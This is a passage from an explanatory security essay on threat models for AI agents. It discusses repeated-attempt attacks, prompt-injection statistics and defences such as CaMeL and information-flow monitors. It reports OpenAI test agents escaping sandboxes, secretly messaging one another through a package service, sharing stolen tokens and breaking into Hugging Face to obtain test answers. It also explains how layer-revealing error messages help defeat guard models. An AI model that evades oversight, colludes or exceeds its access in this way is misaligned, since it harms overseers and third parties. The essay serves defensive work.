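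If the system reveals which layer rejected an attempt, the attacker can work on the first layer alone, which takes about 100 attempts. The attacker then keeps whatever got through and varies only the rest until an attempt also passes the second layer, which takes about 100 more, for a total of about 200. With three layers, the attacker needs a million attempts without the feedback and 300 with it. In general, the total is the product of the attempts needed for each layer if the attacker has to pass them all at once, and the sum if the attacker can solve them separately.

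Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS), a system for connecting devices to a home network, let a device join by presenting an eight-digit PIN, often printed on the router. The last digit is a checksum of the other seven, so there are 10 million valid PINs. But as the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) explains, the router's replies revealed whether the first half of the PIN was right. An attacker could therefore find the first four digits in at most 10,000 attempts and the next three in at most 1,000, a total of 11,000 instead of 10 million.

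In *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, Viehböck (2011) tested routers from several manufacturers and calculated how long a complete search would take at 1.3 seconds an attempt. The right-hand column below applies the same speeds to a router that gives no feedback about the first half.

| The router's response to wrong PINs | Longest search with feedback | Longest search without feedback |
|---|---|---|
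| None | 4 hours | 150 days |
| The pauses of one Netgear model, which allowed about 4.2 attempts a minute | 44 hours | 4.5 years |
| A pause of an hour after every five attempts | 92 days | About 229 years |

An average search takes half as long. Viehböck didn't consider even the 92 days safe, because a router typically runs for months and a determined attacker can wait. Without the feedback, the same hourly pause would have been ample. The PIN was reasonably long and the designers could have added pauses, but the feedback made both much less effective.

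Stricter limits inconvenience the owner. One manufacturer, Technicolor, told the CERT Coordination Center that it would lock its routers after ten wrong PINs until the user reset them. Ten guesses give an attacker only a 0.1% chance of finding even the first half of the PIN, but anyone within radio range could disable the feature by entering ten wrong ones. A Linksys router in Viehböck's tests stopped accepting PINs after somewhere between 2 and 150 failures and didn't recover for hours, which he took to be a bug. Passwords have long involved the same compromise, and Cryptosmith's *The Strong Password Dilemma* observes that the features meant to defeat trial and error also make password systems hard to use.

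AI systems easily give away the same kind of information. Suppose the coding agent's harness runs a guard model and then the policy checker, and returns "suspicious content" if the guard model rejects an action and "destination not allowed" if the checker does. An attacker who sees these messages knows which protection to work on next. The harness could instead run both checks every time and return one general refusal after a fixed delay, while recording the real reason in a log that the agent can't read. The drawback is that an honest agent would lose the specific error messages it uses to correct its mistakes.

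Detailed error messages save the attacker fewer attempts if the layers interact. Rewording a message to pass the checker may cause the guard to flag it again. Designers can't count on this, but they can test for it by comparing how many attempts testers need with and without the detailed error messages.

### Measured success rates

Measurements on real models show how far the simple formula can mislead. In January 2025, technical staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of agent hijacking, which is prompt injection against an AI agent, in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. When they repeated the attacks several times instead of trying each once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

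The models in those tests are now old, but the pattern is still useful. If the attempts had been independent, two would have been enough to reach 82%. The repeats must have mostly succeeded in cases where the first attempt was also likely to succeed. For example, the attack might never have worked in a fifth of the cases and worked 71% of the time in the others. The average success rate for one attempt would then be 57%, and no number of repeats could raise the overall rate above 80%. A real attacker would change the attack when it failed, and repeating the same attack doesn't measure the effect of that.

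The figures Anthropic cites for Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100, come from attackers who did adapt. If the attempts were independent and the rate were exactly 0.1%, the figure after 100 would be 9.5%. Rounding may explain the difference, since anything from 0.05% to 0.15% rounds to 0.1%, and those rates would give 5% to 14% after 100 independent attempts. The attempts may have been close to independent, or the attackers' learning and the differences between cases may have roughly cancelled out.

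Extending the series to 1,000 attempts is unreliable. If every further batch of 100 attempts had the same 5.5% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would succeed in 43% of cases. But if a few weak cases account for all the successes, the figure could stay near 6%. Only a test with 1,000 attempts can settle this, and a company whose attackers can make that many should ask for one.

A public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan provides much more data. NIST analysed the results with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. More than 400 participants tried to hijack 13 models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Of 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, and every model was hijacked at least once. Success rates ranged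 from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.7, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs 200 attempts on average to succeed once, and at 8.5% about 12. The difference matters to a company choosing between models, but an agent can make 200 attempts almost as easily as 12. The rates are averages over participants of very different skill. If a tenth of them produced most of the successes, an attacker as good as that tenth would need far fewer attempts than average. Participants in a competition also lose nothing by submitting hopeless attempts, which lowers the rate.

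The participants also found general strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours in the competition and on several families of models. This is strong evidence against treating each target as a fresh problem. An attacker who has succeeded once may already have much of what they need to succeed again, as in the 60-cent attack.

Counts from real intrusions are harder to use. Lorica's title refers to the roughly 17,600 agent actions that investigators reconstructed from the attack on Hugging Face. Many of those actions were steps towards a single goal, so 17,600 is not a valid value for *n* in the formula.

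### Counting attempts against the coding agent

For the company with the coding agent, the number of attempts depends on who the adversary is. A stranger makes an attempt by filing a bug report. Accounts are free, so the only firm limit is how many reports from new accounts the agent reads. If it reads 50 a day and *p* is 0.1%, a stranger who files all of them has an even chance of misleading the model within two weeks. The agent's public replies also give the stranger feedback. The company can lower the limit, but honest users then wait longer for fixes.

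If the model itself misbehaves, every task is an attempt, and the company pays for it. The company also supplies the fresh identities, because each task starts a new session. With 500 tasks a day and a 0.01% chance of misbehaviour in each, the probability of at least one case reaches 63% after 20 days. Ending that session doesn't end the attack, because the next one runs the same model, so the company has to treat one detection as a reason to stop every session. The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and here too they are far from it. The model may tend to misbehave only in a certain kind of task, in which case the company learns nothing about that tendency from thousands of other tasks.

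These calculations give the chance that the model does something harmful, which does not by itself breach the policy. That chance approaches 1 over a few months of ordinary use, so the team can set it to 1, which is what classifying the model as untrusted amounts to. The checker has no comparable *p*, because it always gives the same answer to the same request, and repeating a refused request achieves nothing. Trying a million different requests also achieves nothing unless the rules have a gap, in which case an attacker who has read them may need only one attempt.

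## Which assumptions survive many fast attempts

Repeated attempts don't help an attacker get past a policy checker without gaps, but they weaken protections that worked only because attackers were slow, easily discouraged or expensive to employ. Threat models assume protections of both kinds, often without stating so, because they were written with human attackers in mind. Nine of these assumptions are common enough to check one by one.

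| Assumption | Verdict | Condition or replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary knows the design | Keep | It now holds for unpublished software too |
| Nobody can guess a full-length key | Keep on a condition | The key is random, the software checks it correctly, and no copy lies where an attacker can find it |
| Short secrets and obscure addresses hide things | Drop | A short PIN still works behind a strict limit on attempts |
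| Attackers tire | Drop | They stop when their budget runs out |
| An attack must pay | Keep on a condition | The adversary wants money, and the team calculates with an agent's costs |
| Minor flaws stay separate | Drop | Judge a flaw by what it allows in combination with others |
| Separate attackers or runs do not cooperate | Drop | Anything that one run can write and another can read is a channel |
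| There is time to patch and respond | Drop | Plan for hours, and let software take the first step |
| A human reviewer catches the rest | Keep on a condition | The company, not the attacker, controls how much the reviewer has to read |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Much of the evidence comes from one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. Some agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the solutions to the tasks.

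Hugging Face's investigation recovered about 17,600 agent actions spanning four and a half days, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face told readers of its timeline that most of the actions failed and led nowhere. The agents averaged 2.7 actions a minute, but their pace varied widely, with 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 the next day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

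Several trust assumptions failed at OpenAI. The company had counted on its package service to deliver software and nothing else, much like the team with the coding agent's proxy. It had also treated each test run as separate, although the runs shared one credential for the service and could leave files there for one another. And it had relied on people to stop a dangerous run after an alarm. OpenAI reports that an alarm went off on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced it to agents exchanging messages through the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

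Hugging Face's software processed users' datasets as data, but a malicious dataset could make it run commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacker started from one processing machine, collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. The platform also accepted any valid user token as proof of identity, even though some working tokens were publicly accessible. OpenAI's agents found 14 of them in one dataset.

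In August 2026, OpenAI advised organisations to stop assuming in their threat models that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds in a straight line, or slows down where human attention and coordination run out. It expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and it recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once.

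This is OpenAI's account of a failure in its own laboratory. OpenAI also advises defenders to adopt more AI, and it has an interest in that advice because it sells AI. The facts have better support than the advice. Breached.company (2026) lists three other accounts, from Hugging Face, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and from JFrog, which makes the package service, and finds that all four agree on the forensics.

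The recommendation about independent controls also needs a qualification, because an attacker that can work on the controls separately doesn't have to defeat them all at once. OpenAI's agents got past one barrier after another over several days while sharing what they learned. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds the speed and autonomy new but the techniques familiar, and recommends established defences such as isolation, least privilege and short-lived credentials. OpenAI agrees that these remain vital.

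### Friction and hard barriers

Most of the verdicts depend on a distinction between friction and hard barriers, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) draw in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post for Anthropic. Friction makes an attack slower, more tedious or more expensive, while a hard barrier doesn't weaken under repeated attempts. Carlini and colleagues suggest that protections which work mainly through friction may become considerably weaker, because models run at large scale get through the tedious steps quickly.

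Expertise used to be one of the main sources of friction, since few people could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times in a repeat of the experiment, although the test left out the browser's sandbox. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

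Anthropic was describing its own model, so outside views matter. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* points out that other models are also very good at finding flaws, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, still considers Mythos Preview a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. The two views are compatible, because finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Under either view, scarce expertise no longer counts as a protection in a threat model.

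The line between friction and hard barriers is less clear than the terms suggest. Carlini and colleagues give KASLR as an example of a hard barrier. It places the core of an operating system at a random position in memory, so an attacker who can alter memory doesn't know where to make the change. Yet the same post describes Mythos Preview using one flaw to find the position and another to make the change. The post also reports a case in which the Linux kernel exposes such a position by design. KASLR is valuable because it forces the attacker to find an additional flaw, but an attacker that finds bugs quickly has a supply of such flaws.

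A team can sort its protections by supposing that attempts take no effort and asking which protections would still stop the millionth one. For the coding agent, a missing network route would still work, but scrambled checker code or a warning that someone has to click away would not. The protection also has to actually be in place. Anthropic had security incidents during its own model tests, and believes they would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

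### Complete knowledge and limited power

Defenders have traditionally assumed that the adversary knows the design because designs leak and are hard to replace. Models add another reason, because they can recover much of a design from the finished product. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview compiled programs without their source code. The model reconstructed plausible source code, searched it for flaws, and found some in closed-source browsers and operating systems. None of these flaws were public when the post appeared, so outsiders had to take the claim largely on trust.

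Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) provide firmer numbers in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, also from Anthropic. They gave models security patches and measured whether the models could work back from the repair to an attack on unpatched machines. Mythos Preview built working attacks for 8 of 18 patches to Firefox, whose source code is public, and for 8 of 21 patches to Windows, whose source code is not. Withholding the source code therefore didn't prevent the attacks, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because the flaws and the tests differed.

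Open-source projects have some reason to close their code to keep AI bug-finders out. In the Windows work, which used compiled files, the first crash took 31 minutes, compared with 12 for Firefox, and that excludes about two hours spent preparing the files. Open projects also reveal their fixes early. The Firefox fixes were public for a median of 19 days before they were released to users, and an attacker could study them during that time. If software runs only on a company's own server, as the coding agent's policy checker does, outsiders have no compiled program to take apart.

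But attackers keep whatever code a project has already published, and a project that closes its code loses outside help. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, as saying he receives a flood of security reports made with AI, many of them really good. A project that closed its code would still have the flaws but would hear about fewer of them. Keeping a security fix private until the update ships removes the attacker's head start with much less harm to the project. For software that people download, a team should assume that closing the source only slows attackers down.

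An adversary who knows everything about a design is still limited by its access to the system. Mythos Preview had the complete source code of the Linux kernel and found a number of flaws in it, many of which an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it still hadn't turned any of those into a successful remote attack, because the kernel's layered defences held. Using the same source code, it produced nearly a dozen working attacks for an attacker who already had an ordinary account on the machine.

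Limits on a model's access last longer than limits on its skill. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports an April 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably attack hardened networks on its own. The next release could overcome that limit, but a better model still can't use a credential it doesn't have or a network route that doesn't exist.

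### Long keys and short secrets

Cryptographers chose long keys so that nobody could try them all, and speed hardly affects this reasoning. Suppose an attacker tests a trillion (10¹²) keys a second against a 128-bit key:

2¹²⁸ ÷ 10¹² ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years

On average, the search succeeds halfway through, after about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ years, which is about 390 million times the age of the universe. A million such attackers dividing the work would still need about 390 times the age of the universe.

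Carlini and colleagues rely on a barrier of this kind themselves. They couldn't yet publish most of the flaws they had found, so they published a hash of each document, a short value that nobody can use to recover the contents. Anyone can later check that a document matches its hash. If a model could reverse the hashes, publishing them would have given the flaws away.

The weak points are the software and the people around the key. Mythos Preview found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries. All of them came from programming oversights rather than the mathematics, and some would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. In June 2026, a flaw in OpenAI's package service led it to issue administrator credentials to an agent that had presented a forged credential. Nobody had to guess the 14 Hugging Face tokens, however long and random they were, because their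 owners had left them in public.

An attacker who can make many fast attempts can guess a short secret. Suppose a company shares private documents through web addresses that end in eight random lowercase letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible endings, so trying them all takes 6.6 years if the server answers 1,000 requests a second. But if the company has 10,000 such documents, an attacker who would accept any of them finds the first in about six hours on average.

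An intelligent attacker also looks for ways to shorten the search. To reach a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, Mythos Preview needed a value with about 4.3 billion possibilities. It found that the server gave any caller most of the information that determined the value, so a few guesses were enough. A short secret can still protect a system that stops accepting guesses after a few wrong ones, as a cash machine does, but an unadvertised address usually has no such limit.

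### Tireless attackers and unprofitable attacks

Designers have long counted on attackers giving up, because people lose interest in work that is dull and mostly fails. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. When they struggled, they often turned to methods outside the rules, and they could become more likely to do so as the task got harder and their reasoning got longer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

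An obstacle that would make a person give up can lead an agent to look for another way in. The figures don't prove that failure itself caused this, because an agent that can't finish also works longer and has more chances to stray. The cause matters little for the threat model. SANS, a security training organisation, observes that most plans for responding to an intrusion implicitly assume an attacker who pauses between phases and tires of failure. It is safer to assume that the attacker continues until the money or computing time runs out.

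In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why most internet users come to no harm although so many have poor security. They answered that someone who attacks people in large numbers has to make a profit overall. Knowing the name of a person's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts they would open are worth.

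Their reasoning still holds, but the prices have changed. Suppose that one person in 1,000 uses their dog's name as a password and that each opened account yields $2,000. A thief who targets a million people can then take $2 million. If it costs $6 to have a person find each dog's name, the project costs $6 million and nobody attempts it. If an agent finds each name for 10 cents, the project costs $100,000 and makes a profit of $1.9 million. Attacks that need expertise have become cheap too. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of their Windows attacks at about $2,000 each in model fees.

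Defenders can also make attacks less profitable. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, gives the example of criminals who stole card data from shops' payment systems. Chip cards made the fraud more expensive, and encryption meant that a thief who got into the system often found no useful data. The method stopped being worthwhile even though shops' software still had flaws.

The assumption that an attack must be profitable fails for an adversary that isn't trying to make money, such as a misbehaving model. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, which would have sold for far less than the operation cost, and OpenAI was paying for the computing time.

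### Combined flaws and cooperating runs

Companies repair the most serious flaws first, which was reasonable while combining several minor flaws into one attack took an expert weeks. A system with 40 minor flaws has 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and 91,390 groups of four. Almost all of these combinations are useless to an attacker, and no human team would check them all, but agents can quickly discard thousands of useless ones.

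Mythos Preview's attacks on Linux combined two, three and sometimes four flaws. Each flaw often allowed only one forbidden action, such as reading part of memory. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability to join partial attacks into complete ones was part of what worried Anthropic most in its internal tests.

Severity ratings therefore become less reliable. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Triggering a flaw usually only crashes the machine, so the ratings still have some value. However, the model used one flaw in the "unlikely" group to take full control. Defenders can still use the ratings to decide which flaws to repair first, but a low rating no longer justifies leaving a flaw unrepaired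 indefinitely.

The assumption that attackers work separately was never quite true of criminals, who buy and sell access to companies they have broken into. It also failed for OpenAI's agents, which ran in separate sandboxes. The assumption had seemed safe for such runs because nobody had given them a way to communicate, but the agents made one. In May 2026, an agent left a note in the package service asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and other agents began to find such notes and add their own. By July, they had a system for addressing messages, sharing tools and settling conflicts. The agent that found the 14 tokens posted them in the package service, where runs that started later could use them.

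When runs share what they learn, they can solve the steps of a long attack one at a time. The total number of attempts needed is then the sum of the attempts for each step rather than the product, as it is when error messages reveal which layer refused a request. If sessions can leave anything behind for one another, limiting what a single session can do therefore protects much less than it seems to.

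### Time to patch and respond

When a company publishes a security patch, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Users once had weeks to install the patch, because working out an attack from it was slow and took specialised skill. In a 2020 analysis that Xiao and colleagues cite, attackers had needed a month or more to do this for 16 of 25 flaws.

In laboratory tests, Mythos Preview produced its first working Firefox attack in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. For Windows, the testers compared the model's speed with Microsoft's automatic update service, which typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11. They calculate that the model would have finished all eight attacks before any of those machines received the patch. The Firefox attacks worked only on the browser's script engine, and the Windows ones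 required an account on the machine. A real attacker would still have to find victims and avoid detection, though writing the attack used to be the slowest step.

Investigators of real intrusions found that the time defenders have to patch was already disappearing in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average interval between a patch and the first attacks on the flaw was 63 days in 2018. Google Cloud (2026), whose Mandiant division investigates break-ins, now estimates it at minus seven days, which means attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. This average may not reflect the typical flaw, since a few that spies used for months beforehand would pull it down. Even so, prompt patching can't stop an attack that comes before the patch.

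Intruders also move faster once inside. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, measures "breakout time", the time between a criminal's first access and the move to a second machine. The average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, which CrowdStrike calls a 65% increase in speed, implying about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest case took 27 seconds. Tomlinson and Valerio (2026) of Google report that in Mandiant's investigations, the median time for one group of intruders to hand its access to another was 22 seconds. Mandiant attributes the quick hand-offs to groups that now work directly with partners instead of advertising access on underground markets, so AI isn't necessarily the cause.

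Other intruders still move slowly. Mandiant found that the median time an intruder stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of espionage and North Koreans who had taken jobs as IT workers. Google Cloud describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days, though companies commonly keep their logs for only 90. Defenders who plan only for the 27-second attacker will miss these slower intruders.

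OpenAI had its first alarm two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face but didn't link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after it had ended. Faster people would have helped less than a rule that such an alarm automatically stops the run until someone decides to restart it. The coding agent's company could adopt the same rule, though this would interrupt some work. When a flaw is published, the company can disconnect the affected service until the patch is in place, if it can manage without the service for a few hours.

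### What a human reviewer can still catch

Designers often make a person the last safeguard because people understand context and notice things that no rule anticipated. But people can only check what they have time to read. At one minute per action, reviewing the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion would have taken one person 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Keeping up with the attack in real time would have taken three reviewers around the clock, and six on the busiest day.

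People are already the bottleneck in repairing software flaws. Stenberg spends hours a day on security reports to curl. Anthropic has contractors check each of its model's reports before sending it to the software's maintainers, and fewer than 1% of the flaws found by April 2026 had been completely patched. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, and Carlini and colleagues expect that they may eventually have to relax the human check. That would be reasonable for bug reports, where a mistake wastes a maintainer's time, but it would be a poor precedent for approving an agent's actions.

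A reviewer can also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion, as the on-call staff did in June. They knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognize its significance even after the second alarm.

Human approval remains sound where there are few decisions and the reviewer has time for each. The coding agent's reviewer has fewer decisions to make because they approve finished code changes, not every command. But strangers can file as many bug reports as they like, and each may produce a change to review. Unless the company limits changes per day, an attacker can file enough reports to tire the reviewer out.

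### What defenders gain

An attacker that makes thousands of attempts also fails thousands of times, and those failures leave traces on the target's system. The agents sent so much traffic through OpenAI's package service that it broke down on 4 July, which led responders to discover that the agents had taken over the service. Hugging Face detected the intrusion when a language model that sorts security alerts connected several weak signals. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

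Someone who works out an attack at home from a published patch leaves no such traces. A large volume of failures can also hide the few successes, and Hugging Face had to separate the real damage from decoy activity. Defenders can use decoys too, and SANS recommends using them liberally. A fake credential probably works better against a tireless agent than against a cautious person, because an agent that tries everything it finds is likely to try the fake too.

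Defenders can also run the same search as attackers, and can do so before they release the software. Carlini and colleagues compare this to the arrival of fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they also became an essential tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, after a transition that may be "tumultuous". This forecast comes from a company that sells the models. It is plausible for software whose owners can repair it quickly, but much less so for medical devices and industrial controls, which Xiao and colleagues single out as slow or difficult to patch.

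Defenders need access to a capable model during an attack, and Hugging Face found that it couldn't rely on having one. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, which they ran on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

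## Building a boundary that does not depend on the model

An agent cannot use a network route that does not exist, however many times it tries, but an agent with no routes, files or tools is useless. The company therefore has to grant some access and let trusted parts decide how the model may use it. Narrow credentials do this with few drawbacks. Tracking everything the model reads gives stronger protection, but in one test it prevented an agent from completing more than half of the tasks it could otherwise do.

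### Narrow, expiring permissions

Least privilege for an agent starts with its credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without determining which actions the holder is authorised to take. If a developer lends a coding agent a personal access token, the agent may gain access to every project the developer has ever joined. A token that only allows reading one project and expires in an hour limits what a misled model can do and how long a thief can use a stolen copy.

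*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an authorisation gate for agents that ties each approval to one session and to the exact arguments of one call. By default, an approval lapses after 30 minutes or three uses. If an injected instruction changes the recipient of a payment, the old approval no longer applies and the user has to decide again. Operators can also grant permission in advance with a cap on the amount. The caps apply to each grant separately, so ten grants of $100 allow $1,000 in total.

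Some agents now write their own tools, start helper agents and save their state for later. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime in which none of these steps adds authority over existing files or services. A helper gets at most its parent's permissions. When an agent resumes from a saved copy, any permission the company has revoked since the copy was made stays revoked. Otherwise an agent could undo a revocation by restarting from an older copy.

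Restricting one route can push attacks onto another. In one deployment that Zhang and colleagues observed, the number of attack sequences that succeeded through a reading tool rose from 3 to 8 after the operators restricted command execution. The two counts don't cover matched attacks, so they don't give a reliable rate. Still, a team that restricts one route should recheck the others.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

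Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one session, and Schneider's final check is based on this warning. One of Willison's examples is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public bug reports, read private projects and publish proposed changes. An attacker only had to file a bug report to exploit this combination.

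Willison says suppliers usually fixed such attacks promptly by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do that for users who combine tools from several suppliers. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

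- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

For an email assistant, a designer can remove A (untrusted input) by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B (access to private data) by running it without real data. The designer can remove C (outside communication) by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision. An agent may also change its configuration during a session. For instance, it can browse the web first, then lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. This switch has to be one-way, because the text from the web is still in the model's context.

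Willison objects, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), that the rule marks A and C together as safe. An agent with no private data can still do damage if a stranger's web page leads it to post abuse from the company's account. The rule would cover this case if the account counted as a "sensitive system" under B, but its protection would then depend on how broadly each team reads B.

The coding agent has all three properties. Loading approved packages in advance closes the route through the proxy, and a person already reviews the code changes. But the agent also replies publicly to bug reports, and a stranger could ask it to quote private code. If the company restricted it to eight fixed replies, each reply could still carry three bits of information, so a 128-bit key left in the code could leak in 43 replies. Having a person write the replies would close this channel too.

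### Separating the planner from the reader

An email assistant that can't act on strangers' mail loses much of its value. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an assistant act on such mail by dividing the work between two models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years and thought CaMeL was an exception.

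Suppose a user writes: "Send the March invoice to the accountant Dana names in her last email." With the components that TechSpot describes, the request would go through five steps:

1. A privileged model, which sees the request but not the email, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches Dana's last email, finds the accountant's address in it, fetches the invoice and sends it.
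2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It hands the email to a quarantined model that has no tools, and that model returns an address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. The address came from an email, and the invoice came from the user's files.
4. Before sending, the interpreter consults the policy. A private file is about to go to an address taken from untrusted text, so the policy can block the message or call for the user's confirmation.
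5. The user checks the address and the file and confirms, and the interpreter sends the email.

If Dana's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the planner never reads it and the reader has no tool to carry it out. Separating the models is only part of the protection, though, because the attacker can still trick the reader into returning the wrong address. Without the labels and the policy check, the invoice would then go to the attacker.

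Hiding the email protects the planner from strangers. It doesn't help if the planner misbehaves on its own, in which case only the policy check can stop a harmful plan from being carried out.

The design also needs a plan before any model has read the email, which is impossible for a request such as "do whatever Dana asks in her last message". *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks that change as the agent works, on which the tested versions of CaMeL completed nothing. *PerMIT* is proposing an alternative to CaMeL, and the automated evaluation probably put CaMeL at a disadvantage because it refers uncertain cases to the user. Still, the result suggests that CaMeL suits routine errands much better than open-ended work.

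### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which restricts where information may go after a program has read it. A confidentiality label records who may learn a piece of information, and an integrity label records how much its source can be trusted. In ordinary software, the system can track each value. If a program adds two numbers, the sum gets the labels of both, and the labels on other numbers don't change.

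A language model mixes all its inputs, and any word of its output may depend on any of them. The safe rule is therefore to give the output every warning label that any input had:

L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

Here *x₁* to *xₙ* are the inputs, *y* is the output, and *L* is a set of labels such as "from a stranger" or "private code".

The boundary can't rely on the model to report which inputs it used, because the model is untrusted. Searching the output for copied text isn't enough either, because the output can reveal information from an input without quoting it. For example, if an assistant has read a confidential list of planned redundancies and then advises Dana to put off buying a house, it has leaked part of the list.

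The safe rule leads to label explosion. Once the coding agent has read a bug report and a private file, everything it writes has both labels, including its notes. The next day's session reads the notes and inherits the labels. Before long every output has every label, and a policy that stops labelled data from leaving blocks all communication.

Designers can slow the explosion by starting fresh sessions or keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. FIDES, another information-flow system for agents, lets a quarantined model inspect text hidden from the planner and answer in a fixed format. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", an attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot insert an instruction.

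Some work still needs exceptions to the information-flow rules. Declassification lets confidential information out, and endorsement accepts an untrusted value as trusted. Agent libOS keeps declassification narrow: a person approves the release of one exact piece of data to one recipient, and the system ties that approval to the versions of the sources and their labels. The approval works for only one send, and the sources keep their labels. Permission to disclose a stranger's text also does not make that text a trusted instruction.

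### Checking actions against a record of events

FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, applies these ideas without changing how the agent plans. It records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and draws an arrow from each event to any later one that may depend on it. Before an action takes effect, a reference monitor checks it against rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. One rule amounts to this:

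Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

The monitor refuses any action *a* that sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Both kinds of dependence pass along the arrows through any number of steps. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction, then reads an internal file, and then tries to email an outsider. Arrows lead from both documents to the email, so the monitor blocks it. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, this rule would have let the email through.

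Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite record. In a test with 32 agents running at once, the monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision.

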